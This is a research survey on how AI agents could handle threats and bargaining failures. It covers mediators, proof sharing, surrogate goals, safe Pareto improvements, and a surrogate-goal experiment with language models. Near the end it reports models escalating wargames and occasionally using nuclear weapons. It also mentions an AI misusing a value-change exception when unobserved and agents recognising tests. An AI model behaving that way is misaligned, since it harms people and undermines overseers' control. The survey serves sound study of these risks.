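Using the average of the agents' stated probabilities would be simpler, but Target would gain by understating its belief. If both agents honestly report 0.7, the average is 0.7 and Target pays. If Target reports 0 instead, the average is 0.35 and Threatener has no reason to make the threat.

Threatener has the opposite incentive, so it reports 1. The average is then always 0.5, whatever either agent believes. Target would pay whenever the demand was less than half of the threatened harm, and Threatener could get any payment it wanted by threatening enough harm.

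*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes a partial fix. In its example, two agents play Chicken, but each sees a slightly different version of the payoffs. By default, each plays the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in its own version. A quarter of the time, each concludes that the other should swerve, so they crash. Under the proposed procedure, the agents report their versions, average them and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game. They refuse to combine reports that are too far apart, since a large difference suggests that an agent is lying.

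In the case of threats, the agents might use the average only if their reports are within 0.2 of each other. This cutoff deters lying. If both agents believe the probability is 0.65, Target would have to report less than 0.35 to bring the average below 0.5, and that report would be too far from Threatener's to be accepted. But the cutoff would also exclude two honest agents at 0.7 and 0.3. Such agents most need help, since in the running game their disagreement ends with Threatener carrying out the threat. Clifton acknowledges that some attempts to agree will fail even in equilibrium.

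He also warns that agents could agree on a bad model. If both underestimate the chance of a false alarm, they may put their weapons on sensitive triggers because they think war is almost impossible. Developers who don't coordinate may still train their agents to use incompatible versions of the procedure.

Talking for longer helps if the agents are honest. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives procedures that assume nothing about how the data arise, so the agents don't need a common prior. In one, two agents' estimates get within ε of each other, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of rounds that grows no faster than 1/(εδ). *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also doesn't assume a common prior, and shows that two parties can find one with high probability however far apart they start. Neither result removes Target's reason to understate its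 belief, so neither solves the problem of threats by itself.

### Deferring to a third party

Clifton suggests that agents could let a party they both trust estimate the disputed numbers from public data. In his example, adapted from the political scientist Robert Powell, two countries dispute a territory they can't divide. Suppose the territory is worth 100, war would cost each country 10, and a simulator they both trust has the first country winning 60% of the time. Fighting is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second. Letting one run of the simulator decide who gets the territory is worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second.

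Both countries gain, but they first have to agree on the simulator. Clifton worries about a regress in which each attempt to settle a disagreement creates another to bargain over.

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that neutrality isn't enough to make a mediator believable. A mediator that only wants to prevent a war has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, because a worried side makes concessions. Both sides know this, so they ignore the warning. A side will believe it only from a mediator that partly shares its interests, because that mediator would have told it if the opponent were bluffing.

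Kydd contrasts two warnings. In 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and the ruler didn't believe it. In 1999, Russia warned Serbia to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Serbia accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks this warning worked because Russia was on Serbia's side, though he cites a scholar who doubts that the invasion threat mattered.

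A public estimate that both AI agents must act on prevents Threatener from carrying out the threat whatever the figure is, as long as both agents use it. A third party that cares only about preventing harm therefore has no reason to make the estimate accurate, while both agents have a reason to influence it.

The third party also needs its own source of information. *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) proves that a mediator who knows only what the disputants say can't achieve anything they couldn't achieve by talking directly. If what a disputant tells the mediator can influence the other side, the disputant has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to its opponent. The proof covers disputants who hide their resolve, their costs of fighting or how much they value the prize.

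They also reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators without independent information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They give Robert Gates as an example of a mediator who did have such information. In 1990 he showed Indian and Pakistani leaders American intelligence and war games suggesting that neither country would gain from a war.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in markets where language models trade. A third copy of the model, which acted as a mediator and proposed the trades, did best with complete information about what each side valued. When little information was available, the traders did better by negotiating directly. The comparison is imperfect because the mediator was instructed to maximise total gains, while each trader sought its own.

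Fey and Ramsay think a mediator could hardly discover a state's resolve independently. An AI agent's resolve might be easier to discover, because a third party could examine Threatener's code or run a copy of it in test situations. This is a modest version of the arbitrator Leskelä describes, and it has the same weakness if the agent can recognise the test.

A mediator may be more useful when the parties don't yet know their own interests. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who meets each party privately several times and helps it discover what a settlement is worth to it. In the model, this always allows an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation can't guarantee. But an agent that makes a threat usually knows what it wants.

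### Revealing private information on conditions

Agents could avoid the problem of lying by exchanging proof. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can prove their types but may not want to, because the proof could expose them to attack.

Their example builds on Slantchev and Tarar's model, in which one country makes a final offer to a second that may be strong or weak. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. With the earlier numbers, a strong country expects 0.65 from war. If an attack on the weak point would reduce this by 0.2, the country can expect only 0.45 after admitting inspectors, so it keeps them out and the risk of war remains.

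DiGiovanni and Clifton let each agent submit a device that reads the other devices before it decides what to do and whether to reveal anything. This extends the program games described earlier, in which programs choose only actions. The second country can submit a device that admits inspectors only if the first country's device will make an acceptable offer and leave the weak point alone.

Their main theorem concerns which outcomes such devices can support in equilibrium. An outcome qualifies if it meets two conditions:

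- The agents could bring it about if they all knew each other's types.
- Every type of every agent expects at least as much from it as the others could hold that agent to by punishing it while hiding their own types.

All efficient outcomes that meet the second condition are included. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without making someone else worse off. In the proof, the devices reveal their types to each other and play their parts as long as all the devices match. If one agent submits a different device, the others still share information among themselves but hide it from that agent and punish it.

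This can prevent wars that no ordinary procedure can rule out. In the earlier example of two states that hide their strength, war cost each $10, and no ordinary procedure could guarantee peace because a weak state would pretend to be strong. With proof, it can't pretend, so the states can divide the $100 according to their true chances of winning, $80 to $20 if only one is strong and $50 each otherwise. A strong state then expects $65, compared with $55 from war, and a weak one expects $35, compared with $25.

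Because exact matching is brittle, DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend Oesterheld's program, described earlier, to check whether the others disclose as well as cooperate. The program still cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, so it is slightly exploitable. If ε is 1%, a cheat gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

An agent that shows its code may reveal secrets as well as its strategy. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other fully and report only what their devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

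*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for inventors, who have to describe an idea to sell it but then can't stop a prospective buyer from using it. The two sides' AI agents negotiate inside hardware designed to keep outsiders from reading or altering what happens there. If the agents don't reach a deal, the hardware deletes everything.

Such hardware can protect secrets only up to a certain value, because the companies that run it might collude to steal them. Suppose stealing a secret takes three companies, each with a 50% chance of being caught, and the penalty is C. Under Stephenson and colleagues' formula, a secret is then safe if it is worth no more than 21C. That may be enough for most inventions, but a weakness in a country's defences could be worth more than any penalty a company could pay.

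The agents also have to recognise when they are in a safe place. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) told ten language models that they were negotiating inside such hardware and scored, from 0 to 1, how much they revealed about an invention. The average was 0.45 with no security check, 0.47 after a check that passed and 0.09 after one that failed. Three models revealed less after a passed check. Agents like these would miss many of the agreements that the theorem allows.

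*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing their strategies or code may be impractical for agents, and that their devices may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. They describe their result as an ideal to work towards, because no current AI system or human institution meets its assumptions.

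One of those assumptions is a common prior, so the theorem solves the problem of private information but not that of agents who start from different probabilities. Proof can still make some differences in priors harmless. If Threatener proves that it can bind itself, Target's earlier beliefs don't matter, though Target then has to pay. In the example of the two states, both do better with the settlement than with war whatever their strengths turn out to be, so they would accept it even if they disagreed about how common strong armies are.

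Two states that had revealed everything would still disagree about what the facts imply, so both could be too optimistic to settle. The agents also have to choose among the many outcomes the theorem allows, some of which are extortionate.

### Coordination or robustness

Shah worries about solutions that depend on ideal agents. A rule for combining probabilities is of little use if a trained network doesn't act on anything resembling a probability. That is a reason to design agents that can cope with partners they don't know instead.

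However, the robust policy for a Target that wants to avoid the worst outcome with any partner is to always give in, since it then loses at most 5 instead of 10. Any Threatener that learns this can extort it at will. Judging threats well also isn't enough to protect Target, because the danger partly depends on what Threatener believes about Target.

The same difficulty arises when agents have different ideas of fairness. Stastny and colleagues (2021, abstract in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Publications*) tested "norm-adaptive" policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. These policies cooperated significantly more than standard ones, but some failures remained because of a basic tradeoff between robustness and exploitability. In the repeated version of Chicken from Clifton's post, if player 1 will accept either taking turns or equal payoffs, player 2 can insist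 on equal payoffs, and player 1 loses about 0.85 per round by being flexible.

Another commenter argues that both approaches are sometimes necessary, which seems right. If a few developers expect their agents to meet in very dangerous disputes, they have good reason to coordinate beforehand. But they can't agree on a rule with every developer, and the rule they do agree on may break down, so their agents also need to handle disputes without one. The rule should still reflect Shah's point by being simple enough for imperfect agents to follow and for others to check.

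### When an agent would want to use the rule

Clifton leaves this question open, but suggests the answer may depend on what each agent believes about the other's beliefs. A Threatener that is certain Target will pay has no reason to accept a rule that might lead to a different belief, but one that suspects a mismatch might accept it.

Suppose Threatener thinks there is a 60% chance that Target will give in. The threat is then worth 2.2 to it on average. Let r be the probability that the shared rule will give a figure above the threshold. Under the rule, Threatener gets 5 if that happens and 0 otherwise, so it prefers the rule if 5r is more than 2.2, or r is above 44%. Target thinks there is a 30% chance that the threat is real and expects to receive it whatever happens. It would lose 3 on average by refusing to give in and 5r on average under the rule, so it prefers the rule if r is below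 60%. If both put r between 44% and 60%, both will accept the rule.

This works only while neither agent knows what number the rule will give. If they know it will give 0.6, Target will refuse to use the rule, because Target would lose 5 instead of 3. If they know it will give 0.25, Threatener will refuse, because Threatener would get nothing instead of 2.2. The agents therefore have to be bound to the rule before they see the data for their own dispute, so the principals would need to agree on it early.

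Principals that can agree on how to judge threats could perhaps agree not to make them. A ban would be better for most of them, but they would need a shared baseline to tell threats from hard bargaining, and some way to enforce the ban. A rule about beliefs might be useful as a backup when a ban fails.

The rule should appeal most to a principal that expects its agent to be Threatener about as often as Target. Whichever data the rule uses, such a principal gains in one role what it loses in the other, and it avoids an average loss of 6 each time a mismatch would have led to punishment. A principal whose agent will only receive threats has much less reason to compromise, and will probably hold out for a rule that treats nearly all threats as bluffs.

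## Reducing the damage of a carried-out threat

The principals may never agree on how their agents should judge threats, and a rule they agree on may fail when the agents need it. In either case, some Threateners will misjudge their Targets and carry out their threats. Researchers have therefore also looked for ways to reduce the damage a carried-out threat does.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that draws threats away from what the principal values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

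In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives the example of Alice, who worries that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere, and Alice may still pay to prevent it. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless metal ball instead of killing her.

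Clifton adds a surrogate goal to the running game. Target's principal keeps its original values but gives its agent this goal, which the agent cares about just as much. Each cell lists the payoffs to the principal, to the agent by its new values, and to Threatener.

| | Threatener threatens true goal | Threatener threatens surrogate goal | Threatener makes no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in** | −5, −5, 5 | −5, −5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
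| **Agent refuses** | −10, −10, −2 | 0, −10, −1.9 | 0, 0, 0 |

Threatener loses 1.9 instead of 2 when it carries out the surrogate threat. Threatening the surrogate goal is therefore never worse for Threatener, and it is slightly better if the agent refuses. The agent finds both kinds of harm equally bad, so its concession threshold is still 0.5 and it gives in as often as before.

Suppose Threatener puts p_Th at 0.7 while the agent's p_Ta is 0.3. Threatener makes the threat, the agent refuses, and Threatener has to carry it out, just as it did without the surrogate goal. But the principal now loses nothing instead of 10, and Threatener loses 1.9 instead of 2, without anyone having to correct either agent's beliefs.

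If both figures are 0.7, the agent gives in and the principal loses 5 as before, so a surrogate goal doesn't protect anyone from extortion. It may even attract slightly more extortion, because a Threatener that is unsure of success now gains from a threat if the chance of success is above 27.5%, down from 28.6%.

### Choosing the goal

An agent shouldn't waste resources on its surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. Baumann chose the platinum sphere because such spheres almost never occur. Alternatively, the agent could care about the sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat, but then the agent has to distinguish threats from ordinary trade.

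The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the original one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both goals. Even with the sphere, Bob might threaten to kill her as well as make it, to strengthen the threat. Baumann suggests that Alice's dislike of the sphere should grow with its size, so that Bob can make a stronger threat by threatening a larger sphere instead.

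Threats against the two goals should also be about equally attractive to Threateners. If making the sphere is much easier than carrying out a death threat, Alice will receive more threats. If it is much harder, the change leaves Threateners worse off, and they may punish her for it by attacking her original goal. This balance may not last, since better mining could make platinum cheap.

Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a death threat puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them has adopted a different surrogate goal, no threat involving a single sphere will pressure them all, and Bob may go back to threatening her life. Baumann thinks the family would need matching surrogate goals, which are hard to coordinate.

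### When Threatener doubts the surrogate goal

A surrogate goal works only if Threatener believes the agent cares about it. If Threatener suspects that the agent is pretending, it will expect the agent to ignore surrogate threats and will threaten the real goal instead.

Even a little doubt that the surrogate goal is genuine can make Threatener prefer to threaten the true goal. Let s be the probability that Threatener assigns to the surrogate goal being genuine, and suppose it thinks 60% of Targets would give in to a threat against something they care about. Threatening the true goal is worth 2.2 to it on average, as in the gamble on resolve. Threatening the surrogate goal succeeds with probability 0.6s, so it is worth 5 × 0.6s − 1.9 × (1 − 0.6s), or 4.14s − 1.9. This is more than 2.2 only if s is above 99%.

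The mismatch between 0.7 and 0.3 is an even harder case. Threatener is sure that the agent will give in to a real threat, so it expects to gain 5 by threatening the true goal. Any doubt about the surrogate goal makes the surrogate threat look worse. Threatener therefore threatens the true goal, the agent refuses, and the principal still loses 10. Baumann points out that this is no worse than having no surrogate goal, because the agent still cares about the original goal and responds to threats against it as before.

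DiGiovanni suggests reducing Threatener's loss from carrying out a surrogate threat, to compensate it for the risk that the threat won't work. If Threatener loses 1 instead of 1.9 by carrying one out, it will prefer the surrogate threat when s is above 89%. But it will then gain from making threats whenever the chance of success is above 17%, so the principal will face more of them and pay more often.

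Private information leads to the same tradeoff. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a Threatener that alone knows how much it would lose from each kind of threat, for instance in reputation. Suppose that the loss from attacking the true goal varies between Threateners and is equally likely to be any value from 1 to 3. A surrogate threat with a loss of 1.9 deflects only the 55% who would lose more by attacking the true goal, even if all Threateners believe in the surrogate goal. To deflect them all, the loss from the surrogate threat has to be 1 or less.

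An agent also cannot easily make a surrogate goal believable by acting on it. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that observers learn what an agent values largely from its behaviour. If an agent constantly avoids death, for example, they can infer that it wants to live. A good surrogate goal has no effect on everyday behaviour, so it leaves no such evidence. The agent could spend some resources on the goal to show that the goal is real, but its principal would gain nothing from that spending.

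AI agents may have better options. A developer could include the surrogate goal from the start and let others inspect the agent or run a copy of it. Clifton suggests Target could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has the surrogate goal without revealing how it will respond to a threat. The principal should probably announce the change before making it, since an agent that already hates platinum spheres has a strong reason not to tell anyone.

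### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is "safe" if this holds whatever strategies the agents would originally have used, so nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define the idea for agents that act through programs. Let p be the agents' original programs, f a change to those programs and Uᵢ the payoff to agent i. Then f is an SPI if, for every possible p and every agent i:

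Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

At least one agent must also do strictly better for some p.

Clifton's surrogate goal passes this test in the model with two priors, as long as Threatener believes the goal is real. If p_Th is above the threshold and p_Ta is below it, both sides do better than before. In the other three cases, their payoffs don't change. DiGiovanni calls surrogate goals only approximately an SPI, because a threat that is slightly less burdensome for Threatener may lead it to demand slightly more.

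DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives two reasons to think SPIs are unusually robust. First, the agents don't have to agree on what is fair, which they might never do. Second, in the main examples each agent makes the same demands as before, so adopting an SPI doesn't make their demands more likely to clash or make either agent easier to exploit.

### Simulated conflict

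In Powell's example, two countries let a simulator award a territory worth 100, which saves each the 10 that war would cost. To turn this into an SPI, the countries make the same demands they would make without the simulator, and use it only if they would otherwise have gone to war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which champions fight in place of armies, as a possible precedent.

The countries have to trust the simulator, but they don't have to agree exactly on the odds. If the first puts its own chance of winning at 60% and the second puts its own at 50%, they expect 50 and 40 from war. Both will accept any simulator that gives the first country a 50% to 60% chance of winning. If they put their chances at 70% and 60%, they expect 60 and 50 from war, and no simulator can satisfy both. Simulated conflict can therefore work when priors differ, as long as the difference is no larger than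 the combined cost of war.

The loser also has to accept the result. If the simulator awards the territory to the first country, the second gets nothing by obeying, but its 40% chance of winning a real war gives it an expected payoff of 30. The countries must therefore bind themselves before they run the simulation, so simulation doesn't help if they are fighting because they can't make commitments.

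### Renegotiation

DiGiovanni's agenda also shows how the two AIs in the earlier doomsday example, which demanded 50% and 80%, could limit the damage. In the safer version, each AI keeps its demand but adds a renegotiation clause:

- If the other program has no such clause, follow the original program.
- If it has one, make the original demand anyway.
- If the demands clash, propose a less destructive outcome, and accept it if the other program proposes the same one.

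In the example, both programs propose that each AI try to take over without using a doomsday device. The AIs still fight, and one may lose badly, but they avoid the worst outcome.

Under this clause, neither AI gets what it wants when their demands clash, so the other AI can't win by demanding more, as it could under the cancellation clause described earlier.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that programs like these can turn any such fallback into an SPI. They also prove that each agent will want to add a renegotiation clause if it is certain that others won't treat it worse for having one. In that case, the clause changes the outcome only when both agents have proposed the same improvement, so adding it can't hurt. Since it might not help either, they assume that an agent chooses to renegotiate when it expects to do equally well either way.

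### Inflated demands

Making conflict less harmful may encourage agents to risk it. In the earlier race to claim 100 units, locking in a demand of 60 was worthwhile only if the chance of the other AI doing the same was below 20%. If renegotiating after a conflict would leave each with 35 instead of nothing, that limit rises to 67%. Conflicts would then happen more often, and an AI whose rival didn't renegotiate could still end up with nothing.

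The same temptation arises with surrogate goals, because a principal that knows surrogate threats are harmless would like its agent to refuse them all. If it did, threateners would have no reason to make surrogate threats and would go back to threatening the true goal.

DiGiovanni's reply is that agents should join an SPI only with counterparts that don't raise their demands as a result. The condition can take two forms:

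- **Participation independence:** the agent makes the same demand as it would have if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent makes the same demand as it would have if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

An AI can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone, whether or not they take part, but only because it expects most of them to take part. If it had known that its counterpart wouldn't take part, it would have demanded 50%.

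It is unclear which condition agents will insist on. The first seems enough to make joining an SPI worthwhile, since the counterpart of an agent that meets it faces the same demand whether or not it joins. But if agents need the second, it matters whether a principal adopts the surrogate goal before or after choosing its demands and its responses to threats. If it adopts the goal first, an agent that actually dislikes the threatened outcome will make those choices. If it makes the choices first, it may make them recklessly because it knows it won't bear the harm.

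Participation independence is also hard to verify, because others must check what an agent would have demanded in a situation that never happened. DiGiovanni thinks a surrogate goal might avoid this problem, since others may only need to verify that the agent has the goal and that its principal has fully handed over control.

### Rival improvements

There is usually more than one way to improve on a conflict, and agents may disagree about which to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. If both choose slot 1, the first principal gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each principal 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant might insist on its principal's favourite slot, then propose a different fallback when they fail to agree, which would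 repeat the original problem one step later.

One solution is for each agent to name a set of fallbacks it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the agents get their original outcome. Each agent can also adjust its set based on the other's program, so it doesn't have to offer a modest fallback to an agent that would have accepted a better one.

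Under their assumptions, this guarantees each agent at least what it gets in its least favourite efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, both principals get at least 1. The running game has two efficient outcomes. Either Target pays, which gives Target −5 and Threatener 5, or Threatener makes no threat and both get 0. The same reasoning therefore guarantees Target at least −5 and Threatener at least 0.

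Suppose the threat is about to be carried out, leaving Target with −10 and Threatener with −2. Target can safely offer any fallback in which Threatener gets exactly 0, since Threatener could have had that by never making a threat. Threatener can safely offer any fallback in which Target loses exactly 5, since Target could have had that by paying. One outcome that meets both conditions is for Target to destroy the resources instead of handing them over, so that Target loses 5 and Threatener gets 0. Each does as well as if it had conceded completely, so neither is rewarded for being stubborn, and their combined loss is 5 instead of 12.

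This result doesn't require a common prior, which makes it especially useful when priors don't match. Each agent does what is best given its own beliefs about the other's program, and those beliefs can be wrong. But the proof does restrict them in some ways, and it makes other strong assumptions:

- The agents choose their programs independently, and each can read the other's program exactly.
- Each agent is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the safe fallbacks to its set.
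- An agent that expects to do equally well either way includes the extra fallbacks.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. It seems reasonable for an agent that studies its counterpart's program closely, because such an agent gains nothing by punishing a harmless offer. But DiGiovanni points out in a later agenda that some agents may respond to something cruder, such as whether their counterpart uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against those that do. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives this even a small probability.

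The agenda also reports a flaw in the 2024 procedure. The procedure offers its fallback to any agent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, so a counterpart risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional will fix this, but has not yet confirmed it formally. Even if it does, the procedure guarantees only a minimum, and DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents with conflicting interests may do no better than that.

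### Other plans, and surrogates for surrogates

Oesterheld has also pointed out what he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. Showing that an SPI is better for everyone than some default way of bargaining doesn't show that it's better than every other plan. Suppose Target would pay and lose 5, both by default and with a surrogate goal. If Threatener can predict Target perfectly, Target would do better by committing never to pay, since Threatener would then make no threat. This leaves open why Target should compare the surrogate goal only with the default.

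One answer is for Target to adopt the surrogate goal first, and for its agent then to decide whether to commit to refusing. If Threatener has predicted the refusal, Target loses nothing, as before. If Threatener has misjudged Target and threatens the surrogate goal, the principal loses nothing instead of 10. DiGiovanni and colleagues' work suggests another answer, which is to look for changes that improve on any programs the agents might choose, so that no default gets special treatment. That works only if the agents don't choose more aggressive programs because of the SPI.

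Surrogate goals may also multiply. An agent that now hates platinum spheres has a reason to protect itself from threats to make them, so it might adopt another surrogate goal. Clifton warns that with each new goal, Threatener must lose slightly less by carrying out a threat. If that loss shrinks by 0.1 at each step, it reaches zero after 20 steps. Threatener would then gain from threatening even Targets that almost always refuse, and the principal could lose far more to extortion than with a single surrogate goal.

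Yudkowsky rejected the idea because of this instability, since the agent would want to replace or remove the new goal. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its values, for instance by caring about the surrogate goal's survival for its own sake. He admits that this commitment may prevent useful changes later. An updateless agent may avoid the problem because it doesn't need to change its values. It can follow a policy of treating certain harmless threats as serious if that policy best serves its original goal.

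### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but isn't overwhelmingly confident, because an early AI or its developers might make a commitment that rules them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

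That exception would need careful wording, because an AI could misuse a rule that lets it change its values when nobody is watching. The agenda includes plans to research such risks, prepare a case to present to AI companies, and test whether current models rule out SPIs.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs require others to look inside an agent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs that need only promises about behaviour, which others can check by watching what happens. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce such promises, so people and governments could use these SPIs too.

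One method is a token game. The players promise to act in the real dispute according to the game's result, then choose moves on paper that have no effect by themselves. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which player 2 can also concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so it would never concede by default.

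| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 dares on paper and player 2 swerves, player 2 really concedes and player 1 gives it 3 of the 8. If both dare on paper, they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that they really crash and a 7/12 chance that they both swerve.

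Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. A crash therefore does less damage, but a player also gains less by daring when the other swerves. In the original game, a player that dares gains 2 if the other swerves and loses 10 if the other dares. In the token game, it gains 1 or loses 5. Daring is therefore worthwhile at the same odds, so an agent that maximises its average payoff has no reason to dare more often. Both players prefer the token game even if each still believes that the other will swerve.

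Players without a spare option like conceding may need an outsider. In the same game without that option, the payoffs total 6, or −18 if both players dare. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper, the players sell a claim that pays 24 if both dare on paper and nothing otherwise. If both do, they don't really crash. They choose an outcome worth 6 in total and pay the buyer 24, so each still ends up with −9, plus a share of the price. A buyer who expects each player to dare one time in six values the claim at 24/36, or about 0.67. If the buyer pays that much, the players' average total rises from 5.33 to 6.

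The players must make their promises before the sale and must not commit to any moves until the sale is complete. Otherwise, they could raise the price by making a crash more likely. The buyer must also have no way to influence the players' moves. The scheme assumes that players can pay for any loss, which is plausible for a trade dispute. It is much less plausible when Threatener could destroy what a principal values most, because there may be no payment that would be as bad for the principal as that loss.

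Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But payments made it harder for the players to agree on which SPI to use, because each payment benefits one player at the other's expense. Since the games had random payoffs, these results are weak evidence of how often real threats would allow an SPI.

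### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models care as much about a threatener burning its own money as about the threatener spending that money to hurt the user.

The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and the model advises him whether to give in. If he refuses, ScamCo will spread damaging rumours in the ordinary version, or burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. They sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model advised giving in, and wanted this rate to be the same for surrogate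 threats as it had originally been for ordinary ones.

They compared three main approaches:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, so that it responds to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones.
- The three-step method first asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat, then responds to the new version in a separate conversation.

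They also tried a version of the three-step method with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversation is meant to keep the model from refusing threats because they are harmless. It presents only an ordinary threat, with no indication that the user is safe. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model will respond just as it would to an ordinary threat.

The researchers also checked for side effects using 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a well-designed surrogate goal should behave as usual in these scenarios.

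| Method | Matching the response to ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5% if the model reasoned in writing first, over 10% if not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step method | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |

The three-step method looks best overall, because it almost matches fine-tuning on surrogate threats and interferes less with everything else. It also had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt didn't lower GPT-4's scores on these tests, but Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of them, mostly because it refused to answer more questions. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so the three-step method produced valid responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios with that model.

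Before testing this, the researchers had to deal with some odd default behaviour. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, which harm nobody, as readily as to real ones. One such threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers suspect that people in the models' training data rarely make such threats unless the target has some hidden reason to care. If someone demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves otherwise, a reader will assume that the loaves matter to the target.

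A model will respond the same way to surrogate and ordinary threats, even without a surrogate goal, if it always gives in or, as some models seemed inclined to do, never gives in. The researchers therefore added instructions to ignore pointless threats and give in to sufficiently serious ones. The results show that a model can carry a given response over to surrogate threats, but not how it would respond to threats without these instructions.

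The models also date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers fine-tuned a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in April 2024. Newer models may well be better at following a simple prompt and identifying pointless threats, but they could also refuse more often when they detect that a surrogate threat is harmless.

The experiment tested only Target's side. No Threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would threaten to burn money rather than threaten to spread rumours. The three-step method has short, readable instructions, so it might be fairly easy to show to others, but they would still need to know that the agent was really using it.

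Each scenario also had an obvious surrogate threat and only two possible responses. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a real target might answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one. It isn't clear what the equivalent response would be to a threat to burn money.

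## What language models do with threats and commitments

The surrogate-goal experiment tested only how language models respond to a threat from a fictional company. Other researchers have put models in charge of rival states, given them a colleague that refuses to work, or let them sign contracts with each other. These experiments are relevant to four parts of the theory: whether an agent makes threats, whether it believes the threats it receives, how well it predicts the other side, and whether it carries out its own threats.

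### Crises between model-run states

In an early study of this kind, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models lead invented nations through wargames. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Developers have replaced those models several times since.

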